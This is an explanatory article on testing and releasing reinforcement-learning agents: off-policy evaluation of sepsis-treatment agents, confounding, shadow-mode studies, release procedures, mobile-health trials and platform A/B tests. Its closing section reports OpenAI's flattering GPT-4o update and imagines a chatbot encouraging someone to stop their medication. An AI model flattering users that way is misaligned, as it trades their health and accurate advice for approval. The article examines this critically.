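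Those estimates amount to a crude simulator. The AI Clinician's developers report in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that they used it to generate 2.5 million virtual patients, treated as doctors had treated the real ones. Of these, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of real patients, and the average stay also matched almost exactly. But matching average results under the doctors' treatment is the weakest kind of check.

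### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have done from records made under another policy. The basic idea is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent would have done, and see how they fared. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the most common method, importance sampling, which estimates the value of the agent's policy as

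V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of patients, R is each patient's total reward, and w is a weight. The weight is a product with one fraction for each step of the patient's stay:

w = (p₁ ÷ q₁) × (p₂ ÷ q₂) × … × (p_T ÷ q_T)

At each step, p is the probability that the agent would have chosen the treatment the patient received, given the patient's state, and q is the probability that doctors would have chosen it. Nobody recorded q, so researchers have to estimate it from what doctors did with similar patients.

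An agent that always picks the same treatment in a given state has p = 1 when the doctor agreed with it and p = 0 when the doctor didn't. One disagreement is therefore enough to give a patient a weight of zero. Suppose there are 10,000 records of ten steps each, and doctors chose the agent's treatment half the time at each step. The share of records that follow the agent throughout is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

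which leaves about 10 patients, each with a weight of 1,024. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and 8 of the 10 survived, the estimate is 8 × 1,024 ÷ 10,000 = 0.82. But if 12 records happened to match and 10 of those patients survived, the estimate would be 1.02, a survival rate above 100%.

Weighted importance sampling avoids such absurd results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N. If 8 of the 10 patients survived, it estimates survival at 80%. That estimate still uses only ten patients, so its margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way. If stays lasted 20 steps, fewer than one record in a million would match.

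Real sepsis records are about as unhelpful as this example suggests. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained a similar agent with 750 states and 25 treatments and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had received the agent's chosen treatment throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

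Weighted importance sampling then ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. The only records that match this policy are those of the least ill patients, who needed neither. Estimates from a model of how patients move between states were steadier but far too optimistic. The model predicted that no patient would die under the agent's policy and that the average stay would fall by more than half.

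Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the weights. A report that an agent would have saved lives should therefore state how many patients the estimate rests on and how those patients differed from the rest. An agent will match more records if it suggests several acceptable treatments, each with some probability, or if it stays close to what doctors already do.

The same formula can work much better for a social media feed. Suppose the old system showed a clip to a random 2% of visitors and the new policy would show it to 10%. Each visitor who saw the clip then gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5, and a million visits provide 20,000 usable records. The platform knows the 2% exactly because it set that probability, just as ADAPT's developers know the probability of each reminder because their agent sets it. But the feed's advantage shrinks when evaluating a whole session of 30 posts,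 because the fractions multiply there too.

### Why the sickest patients got the least treatment

Importance sampling assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. If something is missing, confounding can make a helpful treatment look harmful. In this invented example, a high dose saves lives among both very ill and less ill patients:

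| Patients | Deaths with a high dose | Deaths with a low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 360 of 900 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Less ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

An agent that can't distinguish the two groups sees only the bottom row and learns to give everyone the low dose. Under that policy 600 of the 2,000 patients would die, compared with 450 if everyone got the high dose.

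This can happen even when the hospital recorded how ill each patient was, because the clustering may put very ill and less ill patients in the same state. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found that such mixed states bias agents towards inaction. To address this, it gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome when forming the states. It also reported which treatments the records contained evidence for, evidence against or no evidence about, instead of recommending one dose.

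Gottesman and colleagues found a second reason why their agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records therefore contain many deaths after aggressive treatment and almost no evidence about withholding it, so the agent can rate minimal treatment as better. The AI Clinician's developers guarded against this by letting their system recommend only treatments that doctors had given fairly often.

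No statistical test can show that the records include every confounder. Doctors who know the disease have to judge whether something important is missing, such as how the patient looked or when the patient started antibiotics.

The agent's advice can also depend on arbitrary choices by its developers. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering with 100 states from different random starting points, only 26% of the new agents' treatments matched the original's. With 200 states, only 14% matched.

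Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, raise the more basic possibility that sepsis records contain too little variety in treatment to learn from. When they tried to predict how patients' illness would change, knowing what the doctors had done didn't significantly improve the predictions. This is weaker evidence than it may appear because, as with walking reminders, a treatment can matter and still add little to predictive accuracy. But it suggests that any signal about the best dose is weak.

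### The critique and the reply

In February 2019, Russell Jeter and three colleagues posted a critique titled *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies*. Komorowski and colleagues replied to it the same year. The main exchanges, as the reply presents them, were:

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| Giving no drugs usually scores higher than the doctors' policy, so the scoring method is suspect. | That score uses only the healthiest patients. The AI Clinician gives more vasopressors than doctors do, so it isn't a policy of doing nothing. |
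| One patient's blood pressure and recommended doses illustrate the problem. | One hand-picked patient proves nothing, and the doses came from the critics' own model. |
| The reward ignores short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. | Trials found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and improving short-term measures can worsen survival. |
| Four-hour steps are too slow for vasopressors. | They are coarse, but were a compromise with the available data. |
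| Nearly two-thirds of patients got no vasopressors, so they didn't need the agent. | This assumes the doctors were right. More patients might benefit from a low dose and less fluid. |
| The agent gives vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. | Experts don't know when it is best to start. The agent may have learned some wrong decisions, which is why it isn't ready for use. |
| The second set of hospital records, used to check the agent, had poor data and an implausible 83.5% rate of sepsis. | The rate was about 10.4% once patients without signs of infection were counted, and hospitals with unreliable records were excluded. |
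| The method for explaining the agent's choices is inadequate. | It was meant to explain the policy as a whole, not advice for a single patient. |

The critics had also tried to reproduce the results, but they used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues are right that this attempt can't show whether their own results are reproducible. The attempt also leaves out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all.

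Their reply about scoring is less convincing. It shows that the AI Clinician differs from a policy of doing nothing, but not that the patients behind its score were typical. In the very similar test by Gottesman and colleagues, the few matching patients had unusually short stays. Komorowski and colleagues point out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the agent's treatment more than 5% of the time. This gives some protection against bizarre advice but doesn't provide many matching records. If doctors agree with the agent 5% of the time at each step, only one patient in 400 matches for two steps in a row.

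Later research supports the criticism of the four-hour steps. Sun and Tang (2026) compared step lengths in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* and got the best and most stable overall results with one- and two-hour steps. But shorter steps mean more decisions per patient, so fewer records match the agent's decisions throughout.

Dividing records into regular time steps of any length can cause problems, because doctors don't make decisions on a fixed schedule. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial published in 2026, found that agents trained on regular steps adapt poorly to unpredictable timing. Standard evaluation on records divided in the same way couldn't detect the problem. A good score could therefore lead researchers to start a trial of an unsafe agent.

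Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready to recommend doses directly. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was a proof of concept, nowhere near that stage, and that it needed testing on current patients first.

### Counting unsafe recommendations

Festor and colleagues, who again included some of the original developers, took a different approach in 2022. Instead of estimating how many patients would survive, they asked how often the agent recommended something that specialists consider clearly dangerous. They defined four hazardous scenarios and looked for them at 984,269 decision points in past records:

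| Scenario | Decision points at risk | Unsafe choices by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the large veins, but no fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid, but the maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

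In total, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices and the original agent made 20,079. The agent did better in three of the scenarios, but the difference in the third row of the table could have been due to chance. The researchers then retrained the agent with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe choice, which they set by trial and error. The retrained agent made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

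The result shows that developers can find a specific danger and train an agent to avoid it more often. But a penalty doesn't guarantee safety, since the retrained agent still made almost 19,000 choices that its developers had defined as unsafe. To rule out such choices, developers would have to block those treatments in the states where they are defined as unsafe.

But the counts don't show that patients would do better with the agent. No patient received its treatment, and Festor and colleagues didn't assess outcomes, because that would have required off-policy evaluation with its difficulties.

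The test also covers only a small part of the agent's behaviour. Unsafe choices made up about 2% of the clinicians' decisions, and the count doesn't measure how good the rest were. An agent that gave every patient the same moderate dose of fluids and low dose of vasopressors, however ill they were, would make no unsafe choices by these definitions, even though its treatment would be very poor.

Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" choices may also have been right. Nearly three-quarters were in the first scenario, where untreated low blood pressure was more common among patients who were otherwise relatively well. Their doctors may have judged the low pressure tolerable. Other patients may have been near the end of life, or had a brain haemorrhage for which doctors deliberately kept blood pressure high. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn,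 but acknowledge some will have remained.

They used off-policy evaluation to check that the new penalty hadn't ruined the agent's performance. It gave the clinicians' policy a value of 0, the original agent 99.5 and the retrained agent 90. Sivaraman and colleagues report that the AI Clinician's values can range from −100 to 100. If the same range applies here, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, which is hard to believe of any treatment for sepsis. The numbers are better evidence that the evaluation method overestimates performance than that the agent is nearly perfect.

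### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

A more recent study addressed a narrower question that is more likely to be answerable from past records. Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine first. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide each hour whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. They used records from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals for training and records from 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals for the main tests.

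The agent would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, while their doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 for the doctors. Patients whose treatment matched the agent's advice had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

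This evidence is observational, because nobody assigned patients to be treated by the agent's rule. Patients whose treatment happened to match it may have differed from the others in other ways. The intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS "does not tell us that reinforcement learning is better" at these decisions than clinicians.

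The researchers calculated that, to explain the whole result, an unrecorded confounder would have to be associated with both following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46, which isn't very strong. The records didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and a team that does this quickly may also start vasopressin quickly.

The result also depended on choices in the analysis. When the researchers lowered the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 and was no longer statistically significant. Significance was also lost when they used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. However, two checks designed to expose false associations found none, and the main result was similar across the outside hospital groups.

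Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, also question the reward. The agent lost 20 points for a death but gained 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell, so 20 dose reductions would cancel out a death if discounting is ignored. The researchers recommend repeating the analysis with a reward in which a death always counts for more than the small gains combined.

They also compare OVISS with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. The combined relative risk of death in those trials was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.04, so the drugs may have little or no effect on survival. The trials weren't designed to find the best starting time for each patient, so they don't rule out the OVISS result. But Murray and colleagues are right to be cautious about a benefit larger than the trials suggest.

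A randomised trial called VASSPR compares two strategies for when to start vasopressin in septic shock. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, hospitals are assigned to start it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Doctors can still depart from the assigned strategy for individual patients.

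VASSPR tests two fixed thresholds, so even clearly better results with the lower one wouldn't show that the agent's personalised rule works. They would support starting earlier in general, which doctors could do without an agent. If the lower threshold did no better, most of the case for the OVISS rule would be in doubt, because the rule differs from current practice mainly by starting earlier and in more patients.

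HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the OVISS model in real clinical settings, though Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials before bedside use. In May 2026, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* still described the best time to start vasopressin as uncertain. A wider review published that month, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026), concluded that most evidence on AI for personalised fluid treatment was still retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

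### Shadow mode

Shadow mode tests things that old records can't, such as whether the agent receives current data correctly, how long it takes to respond and how it performs with today's patients. Staff can also check the agent's advice for dangerous recommendations.

A test needs many cases to find rare dangers. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous recommendation once in every 1,000 decisions. A test on 100 patients with 13 decisions each has a 73% chance of including at least one dangerous recommendation. For a 95% chance, the test would need about 3,000 decisions, or 230 patients. A reviewer would still have to recognise the danger.

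Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if someone had followed the agent's advice. Suppose the agent recommends vasopressors at 8 a.m. and the doctor gives fluids instead. By noon, the patient's condition reflects the doctor's treatment, so the agent's next recommendation responds to a situation that its earlier advice might have prevented or made worse. The same limit applies to feed agents. Developers can check whether the agent would have chosen a banned video, but not whether users would have clicked on a video they never saw.

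In XP1, the AI Clinician's first study of this kind, researchers showed off-duty intensive-care clinicians the agent's output on batches of patient data with the names removed. Imperial College London says this let the team develop software for connecting the agent to live health records and check the agent's safety on current UK patients. The registry entry gives no figures for how often the clinicians considered the agent's advice unsafe.

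Sivaraman and colleagues ran a similar test in the United States. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer records of 18,143 patients and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat four past patients on screen. The team chose cases in which the agent disagreed with what most doctors had done. One patient was a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator with low blood pressure. The agent recommended more vasopressors and no change in fluids, while her doctor had given more fluids and kept the vasopressors unchanged.

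Some clinicians ignored the agent and some relied on it. Others followed part of a recommendation and changed or delayed the rest, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "negotiating". Explanations made clinicians more confident in the agent, but they did not follow its advice noticeably more often.

Negotiation matters for safety because it creates a policy that nobody has evaluated. For the 76-year-old woman, a compromise might be to increase both fluids and vasopressors, which neither the agent nor her doctor had chosen. An off-policy estimate that assumes the agent's recommendations are followed in full doesn't apply to that compromise. Developers therefore need to test the agent and the clinician together, even if the agent never gives a drug by itself.

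Researchers also need a way to judge the resulting decisions, since past cases can't show how patients would have responded to other treatments. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used expert ratings of the possible treatments to judge the decisions of critical-care physicians who received AI advice. This method can show whether advice moves doctors towards or away from what experts would do, but not whether the experts are right, and experts often disagree about how to treat sepsis.

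The next study of the AI Clinician, XP2, is designed to run the agent in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units across two NHS trusts. If the treating doctors can see its advice and act on it, the study goes beyond shadow mode. It includes only patients whom doctors expect to survive more than 24 hours and intend to treat fully, so it won't test the agent on some of the sickest people.

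In February 2026, the registry still listed XP2 as not yet enrolling. Its 64 planned participants include both doctors and patients, and its aim is to test whether the system is practical to use on a ward. Imperial College London describes it as preparation for a large randomised trial of whether the agent improves outcomes. That trial would need about 5,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 17%.

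## Moving from the simulator to live users

A trial of 5,200 patients comes late in an agent's release. Before launch, developers should decide what the agent may do to live users, which users get it first, and what result would make them stop, because once results arrive it is easy to find reasons to continue.

### The release procedure

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of steps that grew out of HeartSteps, Oralytics and the cannabis app MiWaves. Developers first compare candidate agents in a simulator, then stream artificial data through the finished software. A few people then use the software under supervision before the real trial opens. Developers have seven things to decide during this process.

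Teams start by setting a pass mark, the result an agent must reach at each stage before moving to the next. It should cover harm as well as benefit. For example, the agent in a walking app might have to add 200 steps a day without raising the share of people who delete the app by more than one percentage point. The pass mark should also specify what the agent is compared with, since an agent can do better than sending no messages and still do no better than sending random ones.

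Teams then list the forbidden actions. HeartSteps sends nothing when the phone's sensors suggest the person is driving. In Rim's design for therapy apps, clinicians write such rules before launch, and the software removes every forbidden action before it compares the rest, so the agent can't choose one however high its predicted reward. This is stricter than the penalty Festor and colleagues gave their sepsis agent, which only made unsafe choices less common.

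Exploration also needs limits. HeartSteps kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 20% and 80%, which gave up some short-term benefit but gave researchers data on both sending and not sending for the next version. The salt-reduction trial in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* used a more cautious learning schedule. Its app sent notifications with a fixed 80% probability for the first two months, and the agent updated each person's probability only twice, at months two and four. The long gap between updates let data build up and kept computing costs down.

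The agent also needs a safe default for when data are missing or its estimates are too uncertain. In Rim's design, when confidence is low, the software chooses the lowest-risk treatment that clinicians have validated and flags the patient for review. If the patient reports suicidal thoughts, it stops choosing exercises and alerts a person. Oralytics could fall back on a coin flip because its worst action was an unhelpful message about brushing. An insulin pump can't safely choose doses at random or stop, so its default should be the patient's usual programmed dose.

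The first live group should be small, and its members should know they are taking part in a test of the agent. On a social media platform, even a small percentage of users can be many people. For example, 0.1% of 400 million users is 400,000 people.

Monitoring has to let staff reconstruct every decision. In one HeartSteps trial, step counts sometimes arrived late, so the agent used estimates. The system later overwrote those estimates with the true counts, and nobody could work out what data the agent had used for its decisions. The MiWaves team kept better records when a bug made its agent use the wrong time of day. It gave the corrected software a new version number, so analysts can separate the decisions made before and after the fix.

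Finally, stopping rules state what event stops the agent, who decides and what replaces it. One case of serious harm that the agent may have caused should be enough to pause it. Teams should be slower to declare success, because repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. A team that tests a useless agent at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data has about a 19% chance of finding a "significant" effect at least once.

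The same seven decisions come out differently in different settings:

| Decision | Reminder app | Drug dose | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Beats random reminders, with few deletions | No more dangerous readings than usual care, then better control | Return visits and survey answers as well as clicks |
| Forbidden actions | Prompts while driving or at night | Doses outside the range clinicians accept for this patient | Posts that moderators haven't screened |
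| Exploration | Wide, such as a 20–80% chance of a prompt | Only between doses that clinicians consider equally good | A few places in the feed |
| Safe default | Silence or a fixed schedule | The usual prescription, with an alert to a clinician | The previous ranking system |
| First live group | A few dozen volunteers | A few hospital patients, with a clinician approving each dose | Volunteers, then a tiny share of traffic |
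| Monitoring | Daily counts of messages and deletions | Continuous measurements with alarms | Hourly, with separate figures for teenagers and heavy users |
| Reason to stop | Deletions or complaints pass a limit | One serious event that the dose may have caused | Complaints or signs of distress pass a limit |

### How many people it takes to rule out a harm

Suppose a pilot treats 300 people and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm is *p* per person, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* people is

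(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

By the usual 95% standard, a rate remains plausible as long as this chance is at least 5%. Since e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05, the highest plausible rate is the one where *np* = 3, which gives

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

If a pilot seriously harms none of its n users, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 people, the limit is 1%. Such a result is therefore compatible with an agent that would seriously harm 10,000 people in an app with a million users.

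To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, developers need to test the agent with 30,000 people and find that none are harmed. If one person is harmed, they need about 47,000 people. Each person also has to use the agent long enough for the harm to appear, so a one-week test with 30,000 people reveals little about harm that takes a year.

Even 30,000 people are enough only if the harm never happens without the agent. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 people have a bad fall during the study anyway, and a walking app raises that to 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a trial would need about 1.6 million people in each of its two groups. Hardly any health project can recruit that many, although a large platform can.

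Simulated patients can't make up for a shortage of real ones, even though they are easy to generate. The ADAPT team simulated 15,000 participants for each candidate agent in each version of its simulator, but it built all of them from 28 people. If none of those 28 reacted badly to reminders, none of the 15,000 will either. Simulating more patients only gives a more precise estimate of the simulator's own rate of harm. If the simulator has no rule that makes anyone slip on an icy pavement, it will record no such falls, however many patients it simulates.

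Data from real people in an earlier trial are stronger evidence, but only if those people resemble the next users. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* points out that the second HeartSteps trial differed from the first in more than its participants. The original activity tracker was no longer available, and the new agent used a measure of app engagement that the first trial had not recorded.

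People's daily rhythms can also differ between trials. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares later HeartSteps trials, which had 59, 60 and 79 participants. The Seattle participants walked most between noon and 3 p.m. Those in Southern California, whose trial began after the pandemic started, walked most in the early morning and late afternoon. A team that tested its reminder times only on simulated Seattle participants would have chosen the wrong hours for Southern California.

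### HeartSteps and the REINFORCE trial

HeartSteps began as a micro-randomised trial. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* explains that such a trial randomises each person again at every decision, often several times a day, so that researchers can measure the effect of individual messages. In the first HeartSteps trial, suggestions to walk raised people's step counts over the next half hour, but *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that researchers could no longer detect this effect by day 29.

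*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports that the first eight participants to use the learning version of the app averaged 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision point than they had in the week before they got the app. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, and people who have just joined an exercise study may walk more whatever the app does.

In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined whether the HeartSteps agents had really learned anything about individual users. Each of 91 users had a separate agent, which sent suggestions with a fixed 25% probability for a week before it began choosing whether to send them. The researchers had enough data to judge 63 of the users. To see what could appear by chance, they used the same kind of reruns that the Oralytics team later used.

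For 18 of the 63 users, the agent's estimates strongly favoured either sending or not sending suggestions throughout. About a fifth of the 500 reruns produced at least as many such users, so that count could easily be due to chance. But for 17 of the 18, the estimates favoured sending, and no rerun produced that many. The agents had probably detected a real benefit for many people. However, learning that suggestions help someone is much simpler than learning when to send them, and a fixed schedule could use that knowledge just as well.

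The REINFORCE trial tested whether an agent could get people to take their diabetes pills. Researchers assigned 60 patients to receive either daily text messages or none for six months (*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*). Electronic bottles recorded when patients took their pills. The agent, a contextual bandit, chose features of each message, such as whether it stressed the benefits of the medicine or the dangers of skipping it. Its reward was the share of the day's doses that the patient took.

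Patients texted by the agent took 74.3% of their doses, and the control group took 67.7%. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. This estimate is encouraging but very imprecise. Adherence varied far more from patient to patient than the researchers had expected. The control group got no messages, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the agent's learning from the benefit of daily texts. The researchers say they left out a group with generic messages partly to test the largest possible effect.

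The salt-reduction trial has a better design for that purpose. After two months, it randomly assigns people who have been getting notifications either to keep the fixed 80% chance of receiving one or to switch to the learning agent. Its weakness is that the agent is rewarded when the person opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a shop or restaurant. Someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need to open the app, so the agent would get no reward even though the person had learned what the app was meant to teach. The designers foresaw this and accepted that the agent might send too few messages late in the trial.

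### PEARL

The PEARL trial is many times larger than either. A team from Google, which owns Fitbit, and several other institutions enrolled 13,463 American Fitbit users in early 2024. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports the results. For 60 days, one group got no nudges and the other three got one a day. A random draw picked the second group's nudges, a fixed rule picked the third's from each person's answers to a survey about barriers to exercise, and a contextual bandit picked the fourth's.

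The bandit chose one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and whether to send the message in the morning or the afternoon. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours compared with the person's usual level. The team retrained it every week on data from everyone in its group. The table gives the bandit group's extra gain in daily steps over each of the others:

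| Compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 296 | 210 |
| Random nudges | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Fixed rules | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

Lee and colleagues chose four comparisons in advance as their main test, all for the second month: bandit against random nudges, bandit against fixed rules, fixed rules against random nudges, and random nudges against no nudges. None was statistically significant. The bandit's lead over no nudges, which is prominent in the paper's summary, was significant but wasn't one of the four. A developer who required the agent to beat random nudges in the second month would have had to rework it.

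People in the control group, who got no nudges, still added 289 steps a day between the month before the study and its second month, compared with 490 in the bandit group. More than half of the bandit group's improvement would therefore probably have happened without the nudges, which is a good reason to distrust before-and-after figures like the early ones from HeartSteps.

Other details make the result harder to interpret. The analysis covers 7,711 people, 57% of those enrolled, because the others withdrew, wore their trackers too little or turned out to be ineligible. It includes 59% of the bandit group but 55% of the control group, so the groups may no longer be quite comparable. The paper's description of exploration is also inconsistent. Its formula implies that the bandit chose at random 70–80% of the time, but its explanation of the formula implies 20–30%. If the formula is right,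 the bandit group received mostly random nudges, and the trial was a weak test of what the agent had learned.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect shrank because the agent was rewarded only for the next day's steps, not for keeping people interested. This is plausible, and it is the usual weakness of a bandit. There was little sign that the nudges drove people away, since withdrawals were highest in the group that got none. The surveys provide limited evidence, because 78% of respondents in the bandit group would recommend the nudges to friends, but so would 49% of those in the control group, who had never received one.

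Two large trials, PEARL and the texting trial by Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, found no lasting advantage for a learning agent over random messages. Daily nudges may still be worth sending, but a developer who wants to add learning, and the monitoring it requires, has to show that it improves on a much simpler system. *MoveMentor* sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of another bandit-based exercise assistant. That trial may add evidence on whether such agents keep people engaged.

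### From prompts to treatment

The agents in these trials chose the wording and timing of messages. Even in REINFORCE, doctors had already prescribed the drugs, and a bad choice by the agent meant only a badly worded text. A good safety record with such messages is no evidence that an agent can safely choose a dose.

There is much less live evidence on doses. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning system to set insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The system had learned partly from a simulated patient fitted to hospital records. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, and hospital patients on insulin often improve under ordinary care. The absence of severe episodes in 16 patients is also compatible,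 by exact calculation, with a true rate as high as 17%.

A treatment agent should also learn more slowly than a reminder agent. If its policy changes every night, doctors never test one rule long enough to know how safe it is. It is safer to freeze the policy during a trial and update it between trials. Gazi and colleagues describe people making such revisions even for HeartSteps, whose team has dropped ineffective messages, changed the reward and added sensors between trials. A reminder app can combine these revisions with nightly learning, but an agent that chooses drugs should rely on them alone until much larger trials have shown that nightly learning is safe.

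### Live agents on platforms

Social media companies have gone much further with live use. In 2018, Facebook engineers described Horizon, a reinforcement-learning system they used for push notifications, among other things. The agent decided whether to send or drop each notification. Its reward was based on the user's activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The engineers used past records to estimate how well new policies would perform before trying them on users.

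A year later, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described an agent that chose among millions of videos on YouTube. They trained it on logs from earlier recommenders, weighting the data much as in importance sampling to correct for those systems' bias toward certain videos. In live tests, they mainly measured how long people watched. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that Chen, in a talk, called the agent YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it had raised views across the site by nearly 1%.

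The 2025 deployments are larger, but their measures of success are much the same. Kuaishou's OneRec-V2, which learns from live feedback, increased the time people spent in the company's main app by 0.467% and in its lighter version by 0.741%. For someone who watches for two hours a day, the first increase adds about 34 seconds a day. Pinterest judged its simulator-trained agent on saves and on videos watched for at least ten seconds.

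None of these headline metrics measures welfare. People may watch for longer because they enjoy the videos more or because they find it harder to stop, and watch time rises in both cases. Google researchers later improved the reward of a similar recommender by adding predicted answers to satisfaction surveys, but viewers can be satisfied with the videos and still lose sleep watching them.

What people click on can also differ from what they want. In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users to rate posts from the engagement-based feed and from a chronological one. The engagement-based feed showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. In an A/B test that counted only clicks, that feed would have looked successful.

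### What short A/B tests miss

Platform A/B tests usually last days or weeks, but some effects take longer to appear. Suppose a new feed makes people use an app 1% more but raises the share who quit each month from 2.0% to 2.2%. Total use would be higher than with the old feed for almost five months, then lower, and by the end of a year it would be 1.4% lower. A two-week test would show the gain but probably miss the loss, unless the company had decided beforehand to count people who quit.

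In 2022, Facebook analysts described a test in which they sent a group of users far fewer notifications. These people used the app less at first, but after about a year they were using it more. A company that ended the test after a month would have seen only the drop and gone back to sending more notifications. In the sleep campaign studied by Luo and colleagues, the rise in late-night use also persisted after the campaign ended.

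The usual remedy is a holdback group, a small random share of users who stay on the old system for months after everyone else has moved. This takes little effort and can reveal harm that develops slowly, but by then everyone else is using the new system. For a feed that might affect sleep or mood, it is better to limit the release to a small share of users until the long-term results are in.

A/B tests also mismeasure the effect of a change when users affect one another. Suppose a new feed makes each person who has it 2 points more hostile on some scale, and everyone, with or without the feed, also becomes up to 4 points more hostile in proportion to the share of their friends who have it. If 1% of users get the new feed, they become about 2.04 points more hostile and everyone else 0.04, so the measured difference is 2. Once everybody has the feed, hostility rises by 6. A bigger test doesn't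 help, because with half of all users on the new feed, the two groups rise by 4 and 2 points, and the difference is still 2.

Researchers can get closer to the true difference by assigning whole groups of friends, or whole cities, to one version. If 90% of each person's friends are in the same group and half of the groups get the new feed, the test in this example measures a difference of 5.6 points, compared with the true difference of 6. However, this makes the estimate less precise, because 200 cities provide much less independent evidence than 20 million separate users.

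Users can also influence one another through the agent. If clicks from the test group retrain a recommender that also serves the control group, the control group's feed changes. PEARL had a milder version of this problem because its bandit learned from everyone in its group together, so one person's steps influenced another person's nudges. Lee and colleagues warn that some of their statistical tests assume independent participants and may therefore overstate the certainty of the results.

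### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI reported that its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in a small A/B test. That was little reassurance, because people often like flattery. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking their medication, they may give the reply a thumbs-up and be in hospital three weeks later, after a short test has ended.

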